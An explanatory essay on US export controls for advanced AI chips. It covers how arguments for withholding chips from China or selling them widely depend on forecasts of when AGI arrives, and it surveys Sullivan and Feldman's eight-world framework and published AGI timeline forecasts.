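# Withholding or Selling AI Chips When the Date of AGI Is Uncertain

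## What is being chosen, and for whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are the processors that companies use to train large AI models and run them for users. American firms design the leading ones, and since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China. Some people in Washington want to keep China from getting those chips, and the machines that make them, for as long as they can. Others would sell American chips to almost anyone, so that the world builds its AI on American hardware and finds it hard to switch. Much of the disagreement depends on when people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. AGI might arrive within a few years, after several decades or never, and a policy that looks prudent in one of those cases can look wasteful or dangerous in another.

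### The chips and the licence

An AI chip differs from an ordinary computer's processor mainly in doing far more calculations at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces AI chips back to the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the Californian company Nvidia released in 1999 for computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and the company turned towards AI. The law treats Nvidia's chip generations differently. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, puts the Blackwell generation one step ahead of the H200, the best chip that the US government has let Chinese customers buy. Nvidia is already selling Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. AMD, another American designer, makes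 a rival to the H200, the MI325X.

Nvidia designs these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with tools from a handful of suppliers. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the scanners that print tiny circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other equipment for the same factories. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Only a few companies can do the work at each of these steps, and nearly all of them are American or in countries friendly to the United States, so a government with influence over those companies can slow down everybody else. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls this the assumption of a technological "chokepoint" and doubts that it still holds. China makes its own AI chips, but in late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, judged that Chinese factories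 lost too many advanced chips to defects to meet even domestic demand. It also warned that any forecast of China's future capacity was very uncertain.

An export licence lets a seller send a specific product to a specific buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences, and the department can do so without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination country, the buyer's nationality and sometimes the intended use. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers of advanced GPUs needed licences for about 40 countries, and needed them anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another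 country under an American arms embargo. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example, needed a licence. The rules also continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, and they cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology.

Under a licence requirement, officials can refuse a sale, approve it, or approve it with conditions, which are open to negotiation. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes one such negotiation, based on a House committee's summary of testimony. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for selling H200s to China. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the prospective buyers, and its top lawyer then presented the two companies' position to American officials on a call. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it adopted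 any of the changes.

The current controls on China date from 7 October 2022. BIS says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The controls cover chipmaking tools as well as chips because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them.

### Two decisions, four policies

The US government is deciding both whether Chinese companies may have advanced chips and how freely everyone else may have them, though arguments about chip exports often treat these as one choice on a scale from closed to open. The second dispute is mainly about countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India and Malaysia, which buy or host American hardware but have closer ties with China or looser ties with Washington than Britain, Japan or the Netherlands do.

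Each decision has its own reasons. The Carnegie Endowment, which interviewed dozens of officials, executives and academics about the debate, reports that advocates of tight control would object to a data centre in the Gulf even if no Chinese company ever used it. The host government could steal model weights (the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned), or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was close. Another country would also have joined a race that already tempts the United States and China to cut corners on safety testing. Similarly, someone can want American companies to win the Saudi market before Chinese competitors do and still oppose selling any advanced chips to China.

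The decisions overlap because China can get access to chips through third countries. Smugglers can take chips from Malaysia to China, and a Chinese company may not need to own a chip if it can rent one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, explains why renting went on for so long. BIS had advised that a company supplying computing power ships no product to the customer, so the service fell outside the export rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built a business on supplying Chinese firms with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips into China; the company says it has complied with the rules. Effective denial therefore requires a policy for Malaysia too, so denial here covers the means to rent chips as well as the chips.

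Crossing the two decisions gives four policies.

| | Sell freely to third countries | License or cap sales to third countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold from China** | *China-only denial*: the common middle position, and roughly American practice for the best chips before November 2026 | *Pure denial*: the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule comes closest |
| **Sell to China** | *Pure global diffusion*: market share everywhere, including China | Licensed sales to China alongside checks on everyone else: few people argue for it |

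China-only denial is popular because it seems to offer both a lead over China and a world that runs on American chips. It is hard to enforce, because the more freely chips flow to third countries, the more of them Chinese companies can smuggle or rent. Past some level of leakage, the policy has much the same effect as selling to everyone, with added compliance work.

The odd option in the bottom-right corner has some logic. A licensed sale leaves a record and lets the government attach conditions, and smuggling does neither, so an official might prefer a hundred thousand registered H200s in China to an unknown number smuggled through Singapore. American rules have moved towards this option for the H200. Since the rule of November 2026, Malaysian and Chinese buyers both need a licence for the chip, and either may get one.

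Withholding is also a matter of degree, which the table doesn't show. Which chips count as "advanced" changes over time, so a chip withheld today may be sold later. President Trump has said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in a November 2026 interview he suggested sales might be acceptable in two or three years, once Blackwell is no longer the most advanced chip. On a short AGI timeline (a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the arrival date), a delay of two or three years might cover the whole period that matters, while on a long one it is a minor inconvenience to the buyer.

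### A set of controls called "diffusion"

The AI Diffusion Rule has a confusing name, because "diffusion" is also the term for selling chips widely, and the rule would have restricted sales. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licensing scheme that would have covered the whole world in tiers, along with new controls on the weights of certain AI models. Chatham House calls the rule the fullest expression of the chokepoint argument.

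The AI diffusion rule was named for what officials wanted to control, the spread of advanced AI beyond American borders. They thought Washington should steer that spread, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "new global approach" to it. Older controls targeted China and countries that might pass chips along. Under this rule, nearly everyone would have needed permission to buy American chips unless an exception applied, so countries would have had to earn access. The rule belongs in the pure denial category, although close allies would still have bought many chips.

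In May 2025, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of another set of controls. The title of the Legal 500 note on that later rule, "AI Diffusion" 2.0, uses "diffusion" in its Biden-era sense. Below, "global diffusion" means selling widely, and "adoption" means the spread of AI use through an economy.

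### What each side is after

Supporters of denial want a lead, but they differ on what it is for. The official purpose is military. Taken strictly, it would allow sales to a Chinese game studio, and it would justify shutting out Alibaba or Tencent only if their chips were likely to end up serving the army. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. In Congress the aim is often broader. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December that the race was "not simply about market share", according to Justin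 Hendrix's machine-made *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, stayed with the military purpose and spoke of keeping American AI from the Chinese armed forces.

Outside government, the fullest statement of the case for a lead is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to speed up science enough within a few years to shift the balance of power between states, and he concluded that AI infrastructure should stay in the United States or with its closest allies. The Carnegie Endowment found this approach especially influential among national security officials and analysts who expect dramatic gains soon. It found that some people who worry about AI safety favor a lead for a different reason. They hope that if American firms hold most of the world's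 compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), American companies or regulators will have room to slow down when a system turns out to be dangerous.

Supporters of global diffusion want market share and the dependence that comes with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case on a podcast in April 2026, when he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from that market, so his argument should be discounted as any seller's would be. The Carnegie Endowment reports arguments from people with less at stake, who say that early suppliers in cloud computing and software tend to stay because customers find it costly to switch, and that export controls on American satellites may have helped foreign space industries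 grow. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump had chosen for a senior economic post at the State Department, made a political argument: he wanted an American alternative to Chinese AI "built for surveillance".

Much of this argument is about third countries or software. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted American open-source models to spread everywhere. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, particularly criticized controls on the models themselves. Almost all people in this camp reject controls on software, but some accept limited controls on hardware and may fit the category of China-only denial. Huang's position in April was rarer, since he wanted to sell in China itself. By December Nvidia was signalling that it could support some limits on exports to American adversaries.

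Selling chips also creates dependence only if China is willing to buy them. After Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce its reliance on American technology, according to a Reuters report relayed in izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. The bottom row of the table therefore describes what the United States may offer, not how much China will accept.

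Some officials see chips mainly as a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment calls this a strategy of leverage and finds it among diplomats and promoters of international safety standards, who would trade access for concessions. Trump's practice looks like a cruder version. He allowed the H200 sales in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, and when reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, he suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports. China also has leverage. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, when China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony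 to the United States was about to expire.

The administration therefore has no single view. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese firms as buyers of H200s or as assemblers of servers that use them. According to BIS, as reported in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. Congress is closer to agreement, with House leaders of both parties backing new chip restrictions. But votes for those restrictions are weak evidence of whether denial works, because the push gathered force after Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, and after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

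Chatham House, a London institute, fits neither camp. It argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to hold China back, because smuggling is widespread and because companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, get more out of the hardware they have. It recommends adding other controls, including checks on who may use frontier models through the cloud, and wants allies to run them jointly.

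### The rules in December 2026

Blackwell and newer chips remain off limits to China. The H200 and similar chips have been open to case-by-case licences since January 2026, although Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them. The newest rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026 and put into effect three days later, also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) estimates that amount at roughly 750 H100s (the H200's predecessor). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer is American-owned, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the UAE, with an exception for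 deals among preapproved companies. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, and by 26 November Nvidia had reportedly paused orders from data-centre operators in four Southeast Asian countries until the licensing process became clearer. Congress may go further within weeks. On 4 December Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary had agreed to put three bills, none of them yet law, into the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require a way to track exported chips, and tighten limits on the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML may sell there.

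## The argument from AGI timelines to chip policy

People who expect AGI in 2028 usually want tight controls on chip exports, while people who expect it in the 2040s, or who think AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, usually want to allow sales. Many of them treat the step from the date to the policy as obvious, but the full argument takes eight statements to write out.

If AGI is near:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years.
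2. A country that is ahead when it arrives, even by a year or two, gains an advantage that its rivals cannot win back.
3. Withholding chips from China now will create such a lead or lengthen it.
4. So the United States should withhold them.

If AGI is far off:

5. AGI is ten years away or more, or will never arrive.
6. By then China will make good AI chips itself, and any lead that came from withholding will have faded.
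7. Meanwhile, American companies that sell widely earn money and gain customers who find it hard to leave.
8. So the United States should sell.

Only the first premise in each half of the argument is about the date of AGI. The other premises are about Chinese factories, customer loyalty and the uses of a lead, and any of them could be wrong whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2048. The argument also assumes that nothing else could make someone with a short timeline want to sell chips, or someone with a long timeline want to withhold them, but several people hold these views.

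### Who argues each half

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief published in early 2025 by the American law-and-economics centre ICLE, presents both halves of the argument: that near AGI favours withholding chips and that distant AGI favours selling them. For the first, it cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested that "super powerful AI" could emerge in 2026 or 2027. For the second, it cites Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and thinks that chip controls mainly help create a Chinese competitor in an industry that the United States dominates. The chip analyst Dylan Patel combined the two, saying that China will win in the long run because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

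Patel also argued that chips would matter even if China copied the best American models. In his view, training a model does almost nothing by itself, and economic growth and military power come from running it at scale, which takes a great deal of compute. If China stole model weights but had few chips, it could run much less AI than the United States.

Thompson doubts that controls on finished chips will work in the long run, but he would tighten controls on the equipment that makes them, because he thinks SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot advance much further until a Chinese supplier masters the most advanced lithography. He would therefore sell China the chips but not the equipment. A long timeline can support that position as easily as it supports selling everything, so the standard argument's conclusion that a long timeline favors selling is too simple.

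The Carnegie Endowment sorted the American debate into three strategies. A strategy of control would confine the best chips, the largest computing clusters and the weights of leading models to a small group of countries: the Five Eyes intelligence partners, allies with a role in chipmaking such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps a few other democracies. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. A strategy of diffusion would spread chips globally. A strategy of leverage would use access to chips to bargain with countries one at a time.

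Supporters of control and supporters of diffusion often disagree about when AGI will arrive. If a breakthrough is coming soon and will suddenly put the leader far ahead of everyone else, any measure that holds a rival back may be worth trying, even if it works only briefly. Supporters of diffusion often expect AI to spread gradually through economies and armies over decades. They cite Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution and, they argue, mostly shrank its own manufacturers' market. They concede that controls can delay a rival, but ask what the delay would be used for.

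The case for using chips as leverage need not depend on when AGI arrives. Its supporters want to bargain now because growing Chinese chip production will make American chips less scarce. The value of a licence to Riyadh depends on when Huawei could fill the same order. The main weakness of the strategy is that Washington may misjudge how much buyers value its chips. If it underrates them, it will accept small concessions in return, and if it overrates them, the customer will buy from China.

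Anthropic has made the longest case for withholding chips if AGI is near. In January 2025, when many people took a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek as proof that export controls had failed, Amodei replied in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made controls "even more existentially important". Anthropic set out the argument more fully in *2028*, published in May 2026. It expects "transformative AI" by 2028, meaning something like a data centre full of geniuses. It argues that the United States may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cuts off smuggled chips and rented foreign computing power, and stops Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). A capability that American laboratories release in 2028 would then reach China in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also thinks the lead would reinforce itself, because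 more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to cut off from chips, so its argument deserves as much skepticism as Nvidia's argument for selling. In its paper, Anthropic departs from the standard argument by describing an open-ended contest on several fronts, including adoption at home and sales abroad, rather than a race with a finish line. It also urges the government to champion exports of American AI. Anthropic therefore wants to deny chips only to China and spread American AI everywhere else.

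Anthropic also gives a reason to withhold chips from China that would still apply if AGI were a long way off. In its bad scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres filled with older Chinese chips across the poorer countries. China can spare those chips because American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, cover much of its demand at home. If that is right, each chip Nvidia sells in China frees a Huawei chip for export, so even someone who cares only about American market share has a reason to withhold chips. Anthropic presents this as a scenario, not a finding, and the argument holds only while Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for both markets.

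Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that Amodei's date had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 in sixteen months. One slip is weak evidence against the new date. Ding's better point is that the argument needs two dates, one for the arrival of AGI and one for its effect on national power. Anthropic expects armies to field new capabilities within weeks. Ding, who has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, expects it to take closer to decades. If he is right, a two-year lead could be worth little even if AGI arrives in 2028, because neither country would have reorganised itself around the technology before the other caught up. It would then matter more that controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry and move supply chains beyond the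 reach of future controls.

The plainest recent defence of selling chips if AGI is far off is Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a February commentary on President Trump's decision to license sales of the H200 to China. Brookings argued that a blockade made sense if delaying China by a few years would give American companies a permanent lead by letting them reach superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) first. But it said AI progress had levelled off, a claim that Anthropic flatly contradicted three months later. Without that justification, Brookings reasoned, a blockade would only hand the top end of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers. The licences it supported came with checks on customers and a cap on Chinese sales at half of what American customers buy.

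Even if progress had levelled off and superintelligence were not near, it would not follow that controls make no sense, unless nearness were the only good reason for them. The government's stated reason was military advantage. Brookings itself cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. One can accept that conclusion without any view on when AGI will come. The controls also came out nearly two months before ChatGPT, which, according to Brookings, turned the conversation to superintelligence.

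### Too late, or aimed at the wrong thing

A critic can reverse both halves of the standard argument and claim that chip policy would do little good on either timeline. If AGI arrives in 2028, the factories that will supply its chips already exist or are half built, and no industrial policy adopted now will change where they are located. If AGI is far off, chips will end up wherever they earn the most money. A ban then works like a heavy tax. It raises prices and rewards smugglers, but determined buyers still get their chips. Over the decades, the gains go to the countries that use AI best, regardless of who owns the processors.

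The objection that export controls take effect too late to matter before AGI is sound for factories and, to a lesser degree, for the machines inside them. It does not apply to finished chips, which a buyer can install in months. A government that expects AGI in 2029 therefore has more reason to argue about this year's H200s than about a lithography machine for a factory that will open in 2030.

The critic also leaves out intermediate dates for AGI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom ICLE quotes, discounted the forecasts of AI chief executives, who have been saying "two years" for a while and have interests of their own, and estimated about 2030 or a little later. By then, today's controls on chips and tools would have had time to work, but China might not have had time to replace what it cannot buy. Controls might therefore matter most if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, and less if it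 arrives in 2027 or 2045. Neither half of the standard argument accounts for this, because each is based on the assumption that withholding chips only becomes less valuable the later AGI arrives.

Using AI depends more on owning chips than the critic suggests. If the United States had ten times China's installed compute and both countries had equally good models, American companies could still run about ten times as many copies. China could narrow that difference by renting compute abroad, but only as long as the provider's government allowed it. The comparison with a tax also supports the case for denial, because a tax on chips leaves China with fewer of them and delays their arrival. Denial can be useful without stopping every shipment. The critic's case is much stronger after 2035. By then China will have had ten more years to build its own industry, and if chips become plentiful, a country's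 skill in using them could well matter more than how many it has.

### Early AGI as a reason to sell

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that a short timeline is a reason to ease controls. On this view, if superintelligence is close and nobody knows how to make it safe, the best outcome is a pause agreed by the United States and China. A pause requires trust, and export controls destroy trust in the field where the two governments would have to cooperate. Successful controls would also make an equal deal harder for Washington to accept, because it would be giving up a bigger lead. The writer thinks the case for controls is stronger if superintelligence is at least a century away. This is one person's tentative post, and it offers no evidence that Beijing would agree to a pause in exchange for chips. But it shows that a short timeline can count against controls when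 the main concern is losing control of AI rather than losing to China.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that a close race tempts companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate, and that safety talks with China go best when the American lead is large. Ding is not convinced. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams keep their progress private, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at high ones. He also thinks stricter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, though he allows that they might be worth it. Neither side has much evidence, since no American lead has yet produced or prevented a safety agreement.

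Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to build the best models belongs to a few companies, whereas the standard argument treats an American lead as though the government held it. He cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. If superintelligence arrives within three to five years, as many leaders of these companies expect, Segal thinks the companies could have extraordinary power. He advises Washington to prepare for an uncertain distribution of power among companies as well as states. Chip controls can widen the gap between American and Chinese companies, but they don't determine who controls the American ones.

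Both halves of the argument also leave out Taiwan. ICLE describes two ways chip controls could make a war there more likely. First, Chinese companies that cannot buy from TSMC lose less if a war destroys its factories, so China immediately has less reason to hold back. Second, controls push China to build its own factories over time, and once those exist, lifting the controls will not restore the old dependence. The first risk applies even if AGI is one year away, so people with short timelines cannot dismiss it as a distant problem. ICLE offers no way to measure how much TSMC affects Beijing's thinking about Taiwan.

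### Eight worlds

In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, added two questions to the one about AI progress. The full text also appears as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions, each with two possible answers, which together give eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, including AI that can improve itself, or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which does impressive things in some fields and poorly in others, and which hits limits for a long time. The second is whether a rival can copy a breakthrough quickly, through espionage, leaked weights, distillation or clever training on old hardware, or whether the frontier depends on a combination of chips, data, energy and expertise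 that is slow to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or holding back, planning to copy American advances and sell cheap versions. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each answer is a point on a spectrum, and they leave room for China to take a middle path.

| World | AI progress, catching up, China | Export controls | American systems abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence, hard, racing | Tighten "to the limits of enforceability", at every layer of the chip supply chain and with allies | Not discussed |
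| Two | Superintelligence, hard, not racing | Not mentioned; protect weights, compute and talent | Selective access for allies and partners |
| Three | Superintelligence, easy, racing | Essentially useless if China has its own computing hardware; otherwise less compelling, but still a way to buy time | The main contest if China has its own hardware |
| Four | Superintelligence, easy, not racing | Not mentioned | Move decisively before cheap Chinese systems fill the gap |
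| Five | Bounded, hard, racing | Still valuable for slowing China, so long as they do not hinder sales abroad | Spread early, to build familiarity and dependence |
| Six | Bounded, hard, not racing | Not mentioned; keep critical elements at home | Welcome partners, with safety ahead of speed |
| Seven | Bounded, easy, racing | Less benefit; in extreme cases they may undermine American sales | A core pillar of foreign policy, with public finance |
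| Eight | Bounded, easy, not racing | Not mentioned | The main contest, as with 5G mobile networks |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. That seems reasonable, since withholding chips matters less when China is not trying very hard, but controls could still matter in the other four. In World Two, they expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and in World Four they warn that China could be racing in secret.

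Among the racing worlds, how easily China can catch up matters at least as much to chip policy as the kind of AI that is possible. Superintelligence is within reach in both World One and World Three, but Sullivan and Feldman advise the strictest enforceable controls in World One and consider controls essentially useless in World Three if China has its own chips. In World Five, which has no superintelligence, they call controls valuable. So someone who expects no superintelligence but thinks China will struggle to catch up has a better reason to withhold chips than someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks China will have its own hardware.

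Someone with a longer timeline can have more reason to want chip controls, as an invented example shows. Ana gives superintelligence an 80 per cent chance and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that catching up will be hard. Ben gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance and hard catch-up a 75 per cent chance. Assume that China is racing, that catching up is equally hard with or without superintelligence, and, for simplicity, that controls are worth something only when catching up is hard. Ana then gives World One (superintelligence and hard catch-up) a probability of 0.20 and World Five (hard catch-up without superintelligence) 0.05, while Ben gives them 0.15 and 0.60. If controls are worth 1 in World Five and *S* in World One, their expected value is 0.20*S* + 0.05 for Ana and 0.15*S* + 0.60 for Ben. Ben should therefore want controls more than Ana does unless *S* is above 11.

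Some defenders of denial would say that *S* is far above 11, because losing a race to superintelligence might be permanent. If so, World One dominates the sum and the timeline again matters a great deal, as in the standard argument. But it matters through the probability of World One, which is the chance of superintelligence multiplied by the chance that catching up is hard. Halving either chance has the same effect, though public debate is mostly about the chance of superintelligence.

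Brookings's argument leaves out how easily China can catch up. It cites Sullivan and Feldman for the idea that chip policy depends on whether superintelligence is imminent, then treats the absence of superintelligence as enough to justify looser controls. But controls are still valuable in World Five, which has no superintelligence. Brookings's conclusion requires World Seven, where catching up is easy. Some of its evidence does support that, since the Chinese company Zhipu built a strong coding model entirely on Chinese chips and the leading models have become hard to tell apart. Those facts concern how fast China can follow, and they would weaken the case for export controls just as much if AGI were due next year.

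Even in the "easy" worlds, China may copy a model easily but struggle to make the chips to run it. Patel's argument about running models at scale applies to that case. In Sullivan and Feldman's World Three, chip controls keep some use if Chinese companies catch up through distillation or theft, but lose nearly all of it if they catch up through hardware. Anthropic adds that distillation itself takes a minimum amount of compute, so a tight enough limit on chips would slow the copying too. How useful the controls are in the easy worlds therefore depends mostly on how well Chinese factories can make chips.

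That partly supports the standard argument. The longer AGI takes, the more time China has to build those factories, so a late date makes easy catch-up more likely, as the argument assumes. The support is weaker if AGI comes early. China would have little time to build an independent chip industry, but American model weights could still be stolen, and a leak can undo a lead in software within weeks. There is also disagreement about how quickly China would catch up. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, which would mean a widening gap, at least for now.

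Another difficulty is that Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off for an extended period, which is not quite a question about dates. Early AGI corresponds roughly to their superintelligence worlds, and no AGI at all to their bounded ones. AGI in 2045 would start in the bounded worlds and later leave them. AGI in 2033, after a slow patch, also fits neither answer well, and a government that had settled into World Five in 2029 might find itself in World One four years later.

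### A base case and a hedge

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each proposal against it. Policymakers should then look at the worlds where the United States is most exposed, above all World One, and try to limit the worst outcomes there even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case is wrong. The National Security Council would run these tests, and the government would keep a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of AI progress, how quickly others reproduce it, and Chinese investment, and would revise the odds of each world accordingly.

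The advice is sensible, but Sullivan and Feldman do not say how likely any of the worlds is, or how much a government should give up to protect itself against one it considers unlikely. An official who considers World Seven most likely could follow their advice and still keep strict controls in case World One turns out to be the real one, while another with the same view could decide that this protection costs too much in lost sales and allow H200 sales. According to Brookings, Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision to license those chips was "nuts", so either he thinks catching up is hard or he would accept large losses in sales to guard against World One.

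A second problem comes from decision theory. A table of possible worlds works best when the worlds do not depend on what the decision-maker does. A farmer can list "rain" and "no rain" because planting wheat does not change the weather. But export controls change how hard it is for China to catch up, as Sullivan and Feldman say. Washington intends some of this effect, since a company with fewer chips trains fewer models, but the controls also prompt workarounds it did not intend. ICLE describes how DeepSeek, limited to a weakened Nvidia chip called the H800, programmed 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. The investor Nat Friedman wonders whether sanctions just teach Chinese engineers to get more out of limited hardware. ICLE answers that engineers who work on such workarounds have less time for other work.

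China's decision to race may also depend on American policy. Beijing will judge how fast AI is advancing and how hard it is to keep up. Export controls directly affect the difficulty of keeping up, and Beijing may also take them as a sign of how fast Washington expects AI to advance. Officials therefore need one set of odds if the United States withholds chips and another if it sells them, rather than a single figure, such as 30 per cent for World One, that applies to both. If controls make China race harder, they will create some of the danger they are meant to guard against.

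## How likely AGI is at each date

Published forecasts of AGI, or something like it, range from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting different events, so each forecast should be given with its definition.

### Four sets of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on political questions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked the panel how likely it was that most of its own members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical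 occupation.

The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, they put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the experts' median from 2050 to the late 2050s, though this estimate is rough because it multiplies one group median by another.

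AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016 on when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round published in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. When the same round asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart. It collected the latest answers in December 2024, almost two years before publishing them. Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 researchers it invited replied, and it thinks staff at the leading companies are underrepresented.

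In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds the Metaculus definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which is lagging, but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

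The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It uses "AGI" only for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and it forecasts two earlier milestones. One is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The other is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

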